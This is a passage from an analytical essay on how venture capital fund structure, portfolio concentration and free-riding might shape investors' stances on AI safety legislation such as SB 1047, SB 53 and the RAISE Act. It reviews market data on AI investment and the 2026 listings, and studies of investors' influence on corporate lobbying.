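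Companies that receive money late in a fund's life do worse. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,043 first investments in very young Israeli startups. Each extra year of fund age at the time of investment cut the chance of a successful exit by up to 5 percentage points, against an average of 23.5%, and reduced the number of later investments by the same fund by 27% of the average. A less complete American sample gave similar results. A startup with an old fund behind it therefore has less money to survive a regulatory delay, and its investor has more reason to object to one.

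But investors can also avoid slow regulation by putting their money elsewhere. Barrot cites a 2011 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, in which close to 40% of VC firms said they had moved investments away from companies researching treatments for cancer, diabetes and other serious diseases because drug approval took so long. The association had an interest in faster approval, so the figure deserves some caution. *Long-term investors can help break VC's short-term trap* (2025) reports a related complaint from the Harvard economist Josh Lerner that the ten-year cycle is choking off money for slow-developing sectors. Avoiding a sector is cheaper than lobbying, but only for a fund that has not yet bought shares in that sector.

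None of this research measured what investors did in politics. Also, the funds under the most time pressure are mostly not the ones with the most AI investments. Walker (2026) notes in *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital* that companies built around AI are held mostly by funds started in 2022 or later, which will not reach their tenth year until 2032 at the earliest. Among funds started in 2017, only 16% had returned their investors' capital by the end of 2025. A good test of the short-timelines hypothesis would need old funds with large AI stakes. These are hard to identify because, as Haran Rosen and colleagues point out, the usual databases link an investment to a VC firm but often not to the particular fund.

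### Open-ended funds and longer waits

Some firms have tried to escape the deadline. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported in October that Sequoia Capital, one of the oldest VC firms, was forming a single permanent fund for its American and European investments. Botha, a Sequoia partner, promised in *The Sequoia Capital Fund* that investments would no longer have "expiration dates". His example was the payments company Square, worth $2.9 billion when it listed in 2015 and over $117 billion by the time of the announcement. A fund that sold at the listing would have missed nearly all of that growth, but also avoided any trouble in those years.

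Sequoia's new structure keeps a deadline on its venture investments. The permanent fund holds shares in listed companies and supplies money to ordinary closed-end funds, which make the venture investments. The structure therefore gives Sequoia a reason to care about harm after a listing, but may do less to relieve pressure before one. Limited partners can also ask for their money back, as The Information observed, and if many did so at once, the firm might still have to sell quickly.

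For most firms, the larger change is that companies stay private longer. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) reports that the median technology company was 12 years old when it listed in 2025, up from 4 in 1999 and 5 in 2000. Stanford and colleagues found that investors had held nearly half of all "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, for nine years or more. More funds will therefore reach their deadlines with valuable shares unsold, which should make them more hostile to delay. But they will still own those shares if an accident happens in the company's tenth year, so they should also be more interested in preventing one.

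Funds can also sell private shares to other investors, or move a company into a continuation vehicle, a new fund that the same general partners set up to hold it for longer. Stanford and colleagues put direct sales of existing shares at more than $80 billion in a year and sales led by general partners at $14.6 billion. Both routes weaken the link between a fund's age and its politics, as does a public listing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public by June 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Investors can usually sell within about six months of a listing, after which the fund's deadline gives them little reason to fear a rule that slows the company down.

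### Concentrated in what?

A portfolio can be concentrated in a single company, a sector or the companies that a particular rule binds. Economists often measure concentration by company with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each company's share of the portfolio. Each company in the twenty-company fund is 5% of the portfolio at cost, so the index is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. At final value, the winner is $200 million out of $275 million, or 73%, and the index is about 0.54, close to the 0.5 of a fund with two equal holdings.

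The general partners spread the money evenly, and the fund became concentrated because one company grew. This kind of concentration is therefore partly a result of skewed returns, and it tends to be highest late in a fund's life, when the least time remains. If a statistical study found more opposition among concentrated funds, it would be hard to tell which of the three features was responsible.

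A fund can also spread its money over many companies and still depend on one sector. A fund with twenty startups that each have a 10% chance of success can expect two successes on average, whether or not their outcomes are linked. But the chance of no successes is about 12% if the outcomes are independent and 90% if the startups all succeed or fail together.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. In *Beyond Picking Winners*, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) estimated how correlated the outcomes of 9,255 venture deals were, by type of founder, place and market, and then simulated portfolios. Correlation hardly changed the expected number of successes but made very large numbers of successes more likely, especially in concentrated portfolios. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, because the simulation used constructed probabilities of success and about 9%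 of the deals in the sample succeeded, against perhaps 2% of venture deals in general. A rule that slowed all AI development would affect every AI startup at once, so owning twenty of them would offer little protection.

Exposure to a particular rule is another separate factor. The table compares three funds, each with $300 million invested entirely in AI. The rule applies only to frontier developers. As in the earlier example of two rivals, it raises the careful developer's value by 5% and lowers the other's by 10%.

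| Holdings | Herfindahl index | Exposure to the rule | Direct effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m in the careful developer, $100m spread evenly over ten companies that use its models | 0.46 | 67% | +$10m |
| $300m spread evenly over twenty companies that build on others' models | 0.05 | 0% | None |
| $150m in the careful developer, $150m in its rival | 0.50 | 100% | −$7.5m |

If the first fund held the rival instead of the careful developer, it would lose $20 million, though its concentration and exposure would be the same. The third fund has the greatest exposure but would lose less than $20 million, because its gain on one company offsets part of its loss on the other. It would be indifferent to a rule that only moved $10 million of value from one developer to the other, but it would care about an accident that damaged both.

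The middle fund could still lose indirectly. If its companies spend 30% of their revenue on access to models and the rule raises the price by 1%, their costs rise by only 0.3% of revenue. The damage would be larger if the rule delayed new models or led developers to stop releasing models that anyone can download. An investor in such companies might reasonably lobby against SB 1047 and ignore SB 53.

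The middle type of fund may be much more common than the other two. PitchBook-NVCA expects a large share of venture investors to receive nothing from the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who pays for lobbying

An investor that dislikes a rule must still decide whether to pay to fight it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many people with a shared interest do nothing about it. If a lobbying campaign defeats a rule, every investor in the sector benefits, including those who paid nothing. Each would therefore prefer to let the others pay, which is the free-rider problem.

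An investor gains from paying for a campaign alone if

s × Δp × G > C,

where s is its share of the benefit, Δp is the change in the probability of defeating the rule, G is the sector's gain if the rule fails, and C is the cost of the campaign. Suppose $10 million of lobbying changes the odds by one percentage point on a rule that would cost the sector $10 billion. The expected gain to the sector is $100 million, ten times the cost. But an investor will pay alone only if it receives more than 10% of the benefit.

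Few venture funds would pay for a whole lobbying campaign themselves. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI developers $100 million in total, and a fund owns 5% of a developer that would bear 30% of that cost. The fund's share is 1.5%, or $1.5 million. The developer's share is $30 million, so it has good reason to pay for the whole campaign. On these numbers, we would expect AI companies to do the lobbying rather than their investors.

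Investors could share the cost. If five funds each have 3% of the benefit and split the $10 million equally, each pays $2 million for an expected gain of $3 million. If one drops out, the other four pay $2.5 million each, which is still worthwhile, and the fund that dropped out expects the same $3 million gain without paying. If a second drops out, the remaining three would have to pay $3.3 million each, more than they expect to gain, so the campaign would not be funded. Venture firms often invest in the same companies and need one another's goodwill, so they should be less tempted to drop out than strangers would be.

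Trade associations spread the cost of lobbying further, across many members and issues. One association's policy page in the *Venture Monitor* covers eight areas, including taxes, crypto, energy and AI. Once members are paying for a Washington office, opposing one more bill costs them very little, so an association's opposition is weaker evidence of its members' concern than a separate campaign would be.

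The condition is stricter for general partners who pay for lobbying themselves. They bear the whole cost but receive only 20% of the fund's extra profit, so the fund needs more than 50% of the sector's benefit rather than 10%. If they also supplied 5% of the fund's money, their share of the profit would be 24% and the fund would need about 42% of the benefit. A single partner entitled to a quarter of the carried interest would need the fund to receive 200% of the benefit, which is impossible. The same thresholds apply when a firm pays for lobbyists from its fee income, because the partners could otherwise have kept that money.

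Whether carried interest can explain a partner's $10 million gift to a super PAC depends heavily on how much the rule would cost the sector. PitchBook-NVCA lists last private valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. A rule that took 10% off both would cost their owners about $182 billion. If $10 million still changed the odds by one percentage point, a fund would need only 0.55% of the benefit to justify the campaign, and partners paying personally would need their fund to have 2.75%. Some venture investors could plausibly have that much, but the calculation assumes a very severe rule, and the one-point change is a guess. If the money changed the odds by only a tenth of a point, the partners' fund would need 27.5%.

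A donor who doesn't meet the condition may have other reasons to give. Olson stressed benefits that go only to contributors, which here might include access to politicians or a reputation among founders for fighting on their side. The donor may also own AI shares personally, want several unrelated policies from the same politicians, or believe that the rule is bad for the country. A large donation shows that the donor cares strongly about something, but it is stronger evidence of a financial motive when the donor's funds have a large stake in the outcome.

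Supporters of a safety rule also free-ride, usually more than its opponents do. If the rule's main benefit is a lower risk of disaster for everyone, each investor's share of that benefit is tiny. An investor that mildly favours the rule will spend nothing, while a developer that expects to lose billions will spend a lot. Lobbying records may therefore greatly overstate opposition among investors as a whole.

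### Limited partners and the "universal owner"

A large pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so it may lose money when one of them harms the others. Writers on institutional investment call such a fund a universal owner, and argue that it should want each company to avoid such harm even if that lowers the company's profit. Such institutions can diversify away the failure of one startup, as Broughman and Wansley note, but not damage to the whole economy. A limited partner of this kind might therefore want a safety rule that its general partners oppose.

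The numbers support this argument less than one might expect. In the previous section's example, the risky strategy gained the venture fund $10 million on average and caused outsiders an expected loss of $20 million. Suppose a pension fund supplied 10% of the venture fund's money and owns 0.5% of every listed company. After carried interest, the pension fund receives 8% of the gain, or $800,000. Even if the entire $20 million of harm fell on listed companies, its share would be $100,000, so it should favour the risky strategy.

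The pension fund would object only if the expected harm to listed companies exceeded $160 million. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the accident would have to cost those companies more than $16 billion. A pension fund that had supplied only 1% of the venture fund's money would receive $80,000 of the gain, so it would object even to the $20 million of harm. The argument is therefore strongest for institutions with small stakes in any one venture fund, and for the largest catastrophes.

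It also counts only harm that reduces share prices, and deaths and injuries may barely affect a portfolio. A universal owner holds shares in the chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms that profit from rapid AI development, so a rule that slowed AI could reduce the value of those shares by more than it reduced the value of the owner's venture funds. Whether the owner should support the rule depends on the size and probability of the disaster, and investors disagree about both as much as anyone else does.

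Limited partners also have little power to act on such a view. They usually have no vote on a firm's politics, and may lose their limited liability if they take part in running the fund. They could refuse to invest in the firm's next fund, but Stanford and colleagues report that cautious limited partners have been concentrating their money in established firms, which can most easily replace an unhappy investor. Limited partners short of cash may also want faster exits, regardless of their beneficiaries' long-term interests. An institution that receives 0.5% of the benefit from a safer economy faces the same free-rider problem as everyone else.

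### Predictions that could fail

These predictions apply to investors who are otherwise similar, especially in size, since large firms have more money to spend on politics. They also assume that investors act mainly on financial interest.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | Funds near their deadline object more to approval before release than to a fee of similar cost; patient owners do the reverse | Both kinds of investor object equally to both kinds of rule |
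| Fund timeline | Firms whose AI stakes sit in old funds oppose rules more often than firms with the same stakes in young or open-ended funds | Fund age makes no difference, or open-ended funds oppose rules just as often |
| Harm after the exit | Investors planning to sell soon resist safety disclosures more than those planning to hold | Intended holding period makes no difference |
| Exposure to a rule | Investors in frontier developers are more active on SB 53 and the RAISE Act than investors who hold only companies that build on others' models | The second group is just as active |
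| Effect on the main holding | Investors in developers that gain from a rule support it or stay out; investors in developers that lose oppose it | Investors in both take the same side |
| Free-riding | Investors with large stakes pay for campaigns; those with small stakes sign letters or do nothing | Many of the largest payments come from investors with little at stake |
| Universal ownership | Pension funds and endowments support rules against catastrophic harm more often than the venture firms they finance | They stay silent or share those firms' positions |

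## Data on returns, exits and AI concentration

The three hypotheses assume, respectively, that venture funds have highly skewed returns, are short of time, and hold much of their value in AI. The data support the first assumption. The second holds for most funds, though less clearly for those that own the most valuable AI companies. The third is true of the market as a whole but much less certain for a typical fund.

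### How skewed returns are

The best-known figures come from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. It gave its pooled, anonymized records to Dixon (2015), who published them in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*. About 6% of the investments, representing 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. If "returns" means total proceeds, and if the funds together doubled their money, those investments returned about 27 times their cost, and the rest together returned 84 cents on the dollar.

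Horsley Bridge chose these funds, so they were probably better than average. The pooled data also don't show how the winners were distributed among the funds. A few funds may have owned most of them, leaving many others with no big success. Dixon found that the best funds lost money on more of their investments than good funds did. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which is now involved in the fight over AI safety rules. He published the data nine years before SB 1047, so he can't have had that fight in mind, but a venture firm has a commercial interest in telling investors that frequent losses are normal.

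Correlation Ventures, a VC firm that chooses its investments with a statistical model, produced a second set of figures from more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reported that 65% of them returned less than the amount invested, 10% returned at least five times that amount and 4% at least ten times. Levine is a venture investor who had invested alongside Correlation in one company. Levine's later *The Markets Are Great ... but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* described a rerun with newer data, in which almost two-thirds of financings still lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times the amount invested.

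The unit here is the financing rather than the company, so a startup that raised four rounds and then failed counts as four losses. If it had succeeded, its first investors might have made fifty times their money and its last investors only twice theirs. The share of companies that became home runs could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

Levine calculated that a $100 million fund with twenty investments matching these averages would return about $206 million before fees. The twenty-company fund in the earlier examples, which returned $275 million, is therefore better than average. If each investment has a 4% chance of being a home run, a fund with twenty investments can expect 0.8 home runs. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 44% chance of getting none, so many general partners will never have a winner that a safety rule could hurt.

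Academic work suggests that venture investors do mind this risk. *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity* (Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models limited partners who can spread their money widely and general partners who can't, because their pay depends on one fund. In the model, general partners demand a lower price for companies with especially uncertain prospects, and limited partners share the benefit. The model predicts that funds with more total risk, including risk that an outside investor could diversify away, will earn higher returns after fees, and the paper's data on individual funds supported this. Data on private funds usually come from investors or managers who agreed to share them, so poor performers may be missing.

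If Ewens and colleagues are right, general partners are more cautious than the diversified investor in Broughman and Wansley's model. None of these sources measured political behaviour. Almost every early-stage fund has skewed returns, so skew can't explain why venture funds disagree about a rule.

### How much of the money goes to AI

American startups raised a record $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies took 82.7% of it, according to the National Venture Capital Association and the data company PitchBook (NVCA, 2026). AI's share was higher in the first half of the year, at $355.9 billion out of $412.7 billion (PitchBook, 2026). The two reports imply that AI's share was about 70% in the third quarter.

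A few enormous rounds account for most of the change. In the first quarter, five deals, for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, made up 73% of all the money, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *资本即产能* (2026). The third quarter had no round on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. AI's share of deal value therefore depends heavily on whether one or two developers raised money in the period.

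Other measures give much lower figures. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up nearly 40% of the value of the whole American venture market, according to GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026* (2026).

| Measure | AI share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deal value, first half of 2026 | 86.0% | Every dollar in every round, whoever supplied it |
| Deal value, January to September 2026 | 82.7% | The same |
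| Number of deals, first half of 2026 | 43.2% | Each deal once, whatever its size |
| Value of venture-backed companies, end of 2025 | Nearly 40% | The whole value of each company, including founders' and employees' shares |

Suppose nine startups, three of them in AI, raise $10 million each, and a tenth, also in AI, raises $910 million. AI's share of deal value is 94%, but a fund that invested the same amount in each of the ten would have only 40% of its money in AI.

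Of these figures, the one for value held comes closest to what is needed to test the third hypothesis, but it is out of date. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion in the first half of 2026. At their last private valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI together were worth almost a third of the $5.7 trillion that NVCA reports for all American unicorns in the third quarter. Unicorn value has been similarly concentrated before, though. According to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, the ten largest unicorns accounted for 51.8% of all unicorn value in 2025, up from 18.5% in 2022 but slightly below the 2016 share of 53.1%.

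### Where the money comes from

PitchBook counts almost any outside purchase of new shares in a startup as a venture deal, even if the buyer is a corporation, a hedge fund or a government's investment fund. In the first half of 2026, corporations took part in 21.1% of deals, but those deals made up 82.6% of deal value. The 82.6% includes money from the other investors in those deals. If a chipmaker puts $1 billion into a $20 billion round, PitchBook includes the whole $20 billion in its total for deals with corporate investors, and also in its total for deals with hedge funds and similar investors if one of them joined the round.

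American venture funds could not have supplied all of the $515.8 billion that startups received. They had $278.5 billion left to invest in September 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026), and they raised another $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if they had spent all of that by September 2026, along with whatever they raised in late 2025, the total would have fallen short. Funds normally spread their spending over several years, so their share was probably less than half. Some of the rest came from foreign funds and from growth funds, which buy into more mature companies and are left out of PitchBook's fundraising totals. Those funds may have much the same incentives as American venture funds.

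A corporation that invests from its own balance sheet has no carried interest and no fund to wind up, and it may want something besides a return. 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and that cloud companies tie their investments to long-term contracts for their services. Such an investor might oppose a safety rule because the rule would reduce sales of chips or computing time, a motive unrelated to portfolio structure.

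The typical venture fund is small by comparison. The median fund that closed in the first half of 2026 had raised $10.8 million, while the average was $188.1 million. In PitchBook's report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan describes a growing split between firms that make a few very large investments in frontier AI companies and firms that spread smaller sums over many early-stage startups. The deal totals mostly reflect the first group. Deals under $100 million, where most small funds invest, accounted for only 12.5% of the money.

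The money that pays for lobbying is concentrated too. In the first half of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion, Founders Fund $10.6 billion and Thrive Capital $10 billion. Together they raised 48.1% of the total for American venture funds. At a 2% fee, Andreessen Horowitz's new funds would bring in $284 million a year. If a few firms of this size oppose a bill, the venture capital industry may appear to oppose it even if hundreds of smaller firms have no view.

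The chair of NVCA's 2025–26 board came from Andreessen Horowitz, according to the association's yearbook (NVCA, 2026). That is no reason to doubt the totals, but an industry association benefits from a definition of venture capital that includes rounds like Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. The $65 billion figure also needs careful interpretation, because it includes $15 billion that investors had committed earlier.

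### How much cash investors get back

Most funds are under pressure to sell. PitchBook's returns report estimates that American venture funds paid out 13.9% of the value of their holdings over twelve months. That is nearly double the low of 7.4% in 2023 but below the long-run average of 17.9%. In the first three quarters of 2025, limited partners paid $46.2 billion more into funds than they received.

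After five years, funds from 2019 and 2020 had returned an average of 13 and 12 cents, respectively, for each dollar investors paid in. These figures are among the lowest for funds of that age since before the 2008 financial crisis. PitchBook adds that funds that pay out slowly in their early years rarely catch up. The 2019 and 2020 funds reach their tenth year in 2029 and 2030, so their managers will be looking for exits while legislators consider what should follow SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

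Selling privately is an option mainly for owners of popular companies. On Hiive, a marketplace for shares in private companies, the top twenty startups accounted for 86.4% of trading by value in late 2025. Buyers of shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 were paying 59.1% less than the price in that round (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). A fund that has to sell its stake in such a company already faces a far larger loss than a disclosure law could plausibly cause.

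Listings are rare as well. Only 18 venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, when there were 992 unicorns. At that rate, it would take almost fourteen years for all of them to list, even if no new unicorns appeared and no smaller companies went public. In June, PitchBook's model put the chance of listing within a year at 89% for OpenAI, 5% for Databricks and under 4% for Waymo. By October, OpenAI had postponed its listing to 2027, according to 虎嗅网.

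### The listings of 2026

American venture-backed companies had exits worth $2.19 trillion in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.62 trillion in the previous ten years combined. Almost nine-tenths of the half-year total came from two transactions, the $1.7 trillion listing of SpaceX in June and SpaceX's $250 billion purchase of the AI developer xAI a few months earlier. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the purchase was not an ordinary sale. PitchBook's total also includes xAI twice, once when SpaceX bought it and again as part of SpaceX when it listed.

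These figures are a poor guide to how much money investors received. When a company lists, PitchBook records the value of the whole company at the offer price, although most shareholders have sold nothing. SpaceX raised $75 billion, about 4% of its recorded exit value.

Anthropic's November 2026 listing is the most important one for the dispute over AI rules because SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover Anthropic as a frontier developer. After its first week of trading, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion, and two VC firms, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, each had a stake of about $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Each stake is about 1.6% of the company. Employees reportedly held $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), more than four times the two firms'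 combined stakes.

Even a 1.6% stake is large enough to justify political spending. In the earlier example, $10 million of lobbying cut the chance of a harmful rule by one percentage point. If that rule would take 10% off Anthropic's value, the campaign would be worth $25 million to a firm with a $25 billion stake. The general partners' 20% share of that gain would be $5 million, so they would lose money if they paid for the campaign themselves.

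At least four venture firms were in line to make ten times their investment or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. A single investment can quickly turn a diversified fund into a concentrated one. Notable Capital put about 10% of the American part of a fund into Anthropic in March 2025, and the investment was worth roughly fifteen times its cost after the listing, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). If the other investments in that part of the fund had held their value, Anthropic would now make up 62.5% of it.

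Faisal reports similar gains for GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and for the asset manager Baillie Gifford. Like Notable, both own shares in Anthropic, but neither is a venture firm. Comparing their positions on AI rules with Notable's could therefore help separate the effect of a fund's structure from the effect of owning Anthropic shares.

A listing doesn't immediately end an investor's exposure. Lockups are agreements not to sell shares for a set period. If Anthropic's lockups last the usual six months, many of its investors won't be able to sell until May 2027. In August, Anthropic was considering longer lockups and a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

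The largest listings have done little for the rest of the venture market. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes the PitchBook analyst Emily Zheng, who said a week before Anthropic's listing that "the IPO window has not reopened." Zheng found that without the largest listings, exit value was as low as it had been at any point since the pandemic. Airtable, a software company worth $11.7 billion in 2021, sold for $1.28 billion. The chipmaker Cerebras listed but had lost about 45% of its value by November. The funds with the most valuable AI holdings are therefore getting exits, while many of the funds most in need of cash own companies that no frontier AI law covers. Market-wide data give little reason to expect fund deadlines to drive opposition to those laws.

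### What is public about individual firms

Market totals can't show any one firm's exposure. A firm could have 90% of its value in Anthropic or none, and the 82.7% would be the same. PitchBook's league tables are more useful here because they count deals by firm. Andreessen Horowitz made 77 investments in the second quarter of 2026, from first rounds to very late ones, but the tables omit the amounts and the number of companies that were in AI.

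Many venture capital firms list their investments on their websites, but a list of names doesn't distinguish a $1 million stake from a $10 billion one. Andreessen Horowitz's list also leaves out companies that haven't given permission. Larger firms report the total assets of each of their funds to the Securities and Exchange Commission, without naming the companies the funds hold. Some public pension funds and universities publish what they have paid into each venture fund and what they have received from it. A researcher can use those figures to estimate how close a fund is to paying carried interest, but not to identify which companies produced the gains.

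Press reports fill some gaps. They put Menlo's stake in Anthropic at $25 billion, but measuring portfolio concentration also requires the value of Menlo's other holdings, most of which are private. Reporters have little reason to write about a firm that didn't invest in Anthropic, so a sample drawn from the news would be mostly investors with large AI gains.

Stock market listings make better data possible. A company's prospectus names shareholders who own more than 5% of it, which would exclude stakes the size of Menlo's and Lightspeed's. But investment managers with at least $100 million in listed American shares must report those holdings every quarter. The reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027 and should give the first official figures for many venture firms' stakes in Anthropic. They will combine all of a firm's funds, so they won't show whether the shares belong to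 a fund that must soon close.

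## Statistical studies of investors and corporate political activity

No published study appears to have compared venture investors' positions on AI bills with their portfolios. The closest is Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, in which nine in ten investors saw a financial opportunity in "responsible AI". That is an opinion about products, and an investor may want to own a company that sells AI testing tools without having a view on whether the law should require developers to test.

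Economists have studied related questions, mostly with data on listed companies, whose ownership and political spending are on public record.

### Whether companies adopt their investors' politics

A corporate political action committee (PAC) collects money from individuals and may legally give each candidate up to about $5,000 per election. In *Investing in influence* (2025), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues compared the PAC donations of listed American companies with those of their institutional investors, such as asset managers and banks, from 1980 to 2018. They examined 67,541 cases in which an investor bought at least 1% of a company it had not owned before.

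Before the purchase, the company was about 4.3 percentage points more likely to donate to a member of the House of Representatives if the investor did so too. After the purchase, it was about 5.6 points more likely, an increase of 1.3 points, or 31%.

Investors might buy companies whose politics are already moving towards their own. Bertrand and colleagues addressed this by studying companies that joined a stock index, such as the S&P 500. Funds that track the index must then buy the company's shares, whatever its politics. The increase after these purchases was 1.2 or 1.3 points, depending on how strictly they defined an index purchase, almost the same as in the full sample. Donations did not converge in the years before the purchase, and the link weakened after investors sold their shares.

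Joining an index could affect a company's donations in other ways, such as by making it more prominent. But Bertrand and colleagues compared donations to politicians whom a particular investor did and did not support, so a general rise in the company's giving would not explain their result. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore fairly convincing for listed companies.

Several of their results suggest that venture firms could have more influence than the average investor in the sample, because they are usually private, often take board seats and expect to be consulted. The effect was stronger when the investor gained a board seat, which happened in about 5% of purchases. It was more than twice as large for privately owned investors as for publicly owned ones, and about four times the average for activist hedge funds, which buy shares in order to change how a company is run.

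The findings on motive fit less well with the claim that portfolios explain politics. Companies with more institutional ownership gave less to politicians on the committees that mattered most to their business. Companies' donations also became more like the personal donations of their investors' employees, and the effect was twice as large for investors who gave mostly to one party. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that investors were spreading their own political views rather than trying to raise profits. The committee result is less secure than the main estimate because it uses all institutional ownership, not just purchases forced by an index.

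If venture capital works the same way, a general partner's party loyalties might predict their position on SB 1047 better than anything in the fund's portfolio. A study that omitted party loyalties could easily attribute their effect to the portfolio.

### Portfolio weight and shared bills

*A hidden hand in corporate lobbying* (Jiao, 2022) studied investors and the companies whose stock they hold, using federal lobbying reports, which name particular bills, unlike donation records. Companies lobbied more when a larger share of their stock belonged to investors who also lobbied, and the two often lobbied on the same bills.

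An earlier version, in Jiao's dissertation, *Three Essays in Political Economy and Corporate Finance* (2020), gives detailed figures for non-financial companies in the Russell 3000 index from 1998 to 2016. About 30% of them lobbied in a typical year. If lobbying investors owned 15 percentage points (one standard deviation) more of a company, its chance of lobbying the next year was 0.8 percentage points higher.

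Jiao also used changes in index membership to test whether ownership by lobbying investors causes companies to lobby. The Russell 1000 contains the largest American companies and the Russell 2000 the next largest. A company that drops from the first index to the second goes from one of the smallest members to one of the largest, so funds that track the second index buy a lot of its stock. In both versions of this test, ownership by lobbying investors increased lobbying. But for the same 15-point rise in ownership, one version implies an increase of about 36 points in the chance of lobbying and the other about 9. The estimates range from 0.8 to 36 points, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

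The dissertation also contains the closest existing test of the concentrated-holdings hypothesis. For about 2.4 million combinations of an investor, a company in its portfolio and a year, Jiao checked whether the two lobbied on any of the same bills in the following year, and found that they did in about 3% of cases. When the company's weight in the investor's portfolio was one standard deviation higher, the chance was 0.3 percentage points higher, a relative increase of a tenth. When Jiao excluded bills about finance, on which the investors had their own reasons to lobby, the increase was 0.2 points from a base of just over 1%.

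In the dissertation, shared lobbying increases with portfolio weight. Jiao's 2019 draft, *The Role of Institutional Investors in Corporate Lobbying*, reached the same conclusion with a cruder measure, whether the company ranked among the investor's largest holdings. The abstract of the 2022 article mentions the shared bills but not portfolio weight, so the weight result is best treated as unpublished.

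The estimate is also a poor guide to venture funds, because the portfolio weights behind it are tiny. Jiao's figures imply that one standard deviation in weight was about 0.3% of the investor's portfolio. In the earlier example of a twenty-company fund, the winner grew to 73% of the fund's final value. Extrapolating the estimate to that weight would add an implausible 70 percentage points to the chance of lobbying on the same bill.

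Portfolio weight mattered for investors who trade rarely, but the estimates for those who trade often were smaller and not statistically significant. This is at most weak evidence against the short-timelines hypothesis, because the difference between the two groups is only borderline significant and frequent traders have little in common with an old venture fund. A trader can sell shares in a listed company the same afternoon a bill threatens it, while a fund in its ninth year may urgently need to sell and be unable to.

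A bigger problem is that lobbying reports omit which side the filer took, so Jiao has to assume that an investor and a company it owns are allies. This is reasonable for many bills, since the investor profits if the company does, but not when a bill helps one developer at the expense of another and the investor owns both. Two organisations may also list the same large budget bill because they care about unrelated clauses.

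Jiao found that bills passed more often when both investors and companies had lobbied on them (12.9%) than when only other groups had (6.1%), and treated this as a sign that investors improve lobbying outcomes. But passage is a bad outcome for an investor who opposes a safety bill. The difference in passage rates may also arise because lobbyists concentrate on bills that already look likely to pass.

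Jiao's weight result therefore modestly supports the idea that investors are more politically active on behalf of their larger holdings. These data cannot show whether investors use that activity to oppose regulation.

### Venture-backed companies and lobbying

Venture-backed companies seem, if anything, to lobby less than other companies. In *The effect of venture capital backing on companies' subsequent lobbying efforts*, Alakent, Ozer and Goktan (2019) studied companies that went public between 1999 and 2014. They found that venture-backed companies spent less on lobbying, except that those with high research spending lobbied more. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they may fit this exception.

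Venture investors may still care about regulation but lobby through their own firm or a trade association instead of through the company. Alakent and colleagues also measured lobbying by companies that had already listed, when many venture investors have sold their shares or are about to. They suggest that future research study companies before they list, when their investors have the most control.

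Alakent, Goktan and Khoury (2020) found in *Is Venture Capital Socially Responsible?* that venture-backed companies had worse records on social responsibility than other companies, but that the records were significantly better when the VC firms were committed to responsible investment. Most venture funds have a similar structure, so this difference among venture-backed companies probably reflects what the investors wanted or which companies they chose. Either could also affect an investor's view of a safety rule.

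### Former officials at venture firms

*From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025) identifies 416 former federal officials who had joined 340 VC firms and become lead investors or board members at 1,057 startups. Nearly all of the ten largest VC firms had employed at least one of these officials.

Officials may prefer to join firms whose startups would have won government money anyway. To get around this, Eliet-Doillet used the federal shutdown that began in December 2018, when many employees missed two pay periods and some agencies lost unusually many staff. Startups in industries that sold to those agencies then had more former officials to draw on. Among deals made in the following year, having a former official as a lead partner or director brought a startup about $1 million more in federal grants and contracts over five years. The average startup in the sample received $0.26 million. The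 estimate could be off because the comparison depends on the depleted agencies, and the shutdown may also have changed how they awarded contracts.

The officials seem to help mainly by choosing companies. Startups that a VC firm funded after the official arrived won between $0.82 million and $2.47 million more, depending on the statistical model. For startups already in the portfolio, the estimates were $0.74 million to $0.86 million, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Eliet-Doillet reports that the difference between the two effects is statistically significant, but the ranges overlap slightly, so officials may also help companies already in the portfolio.

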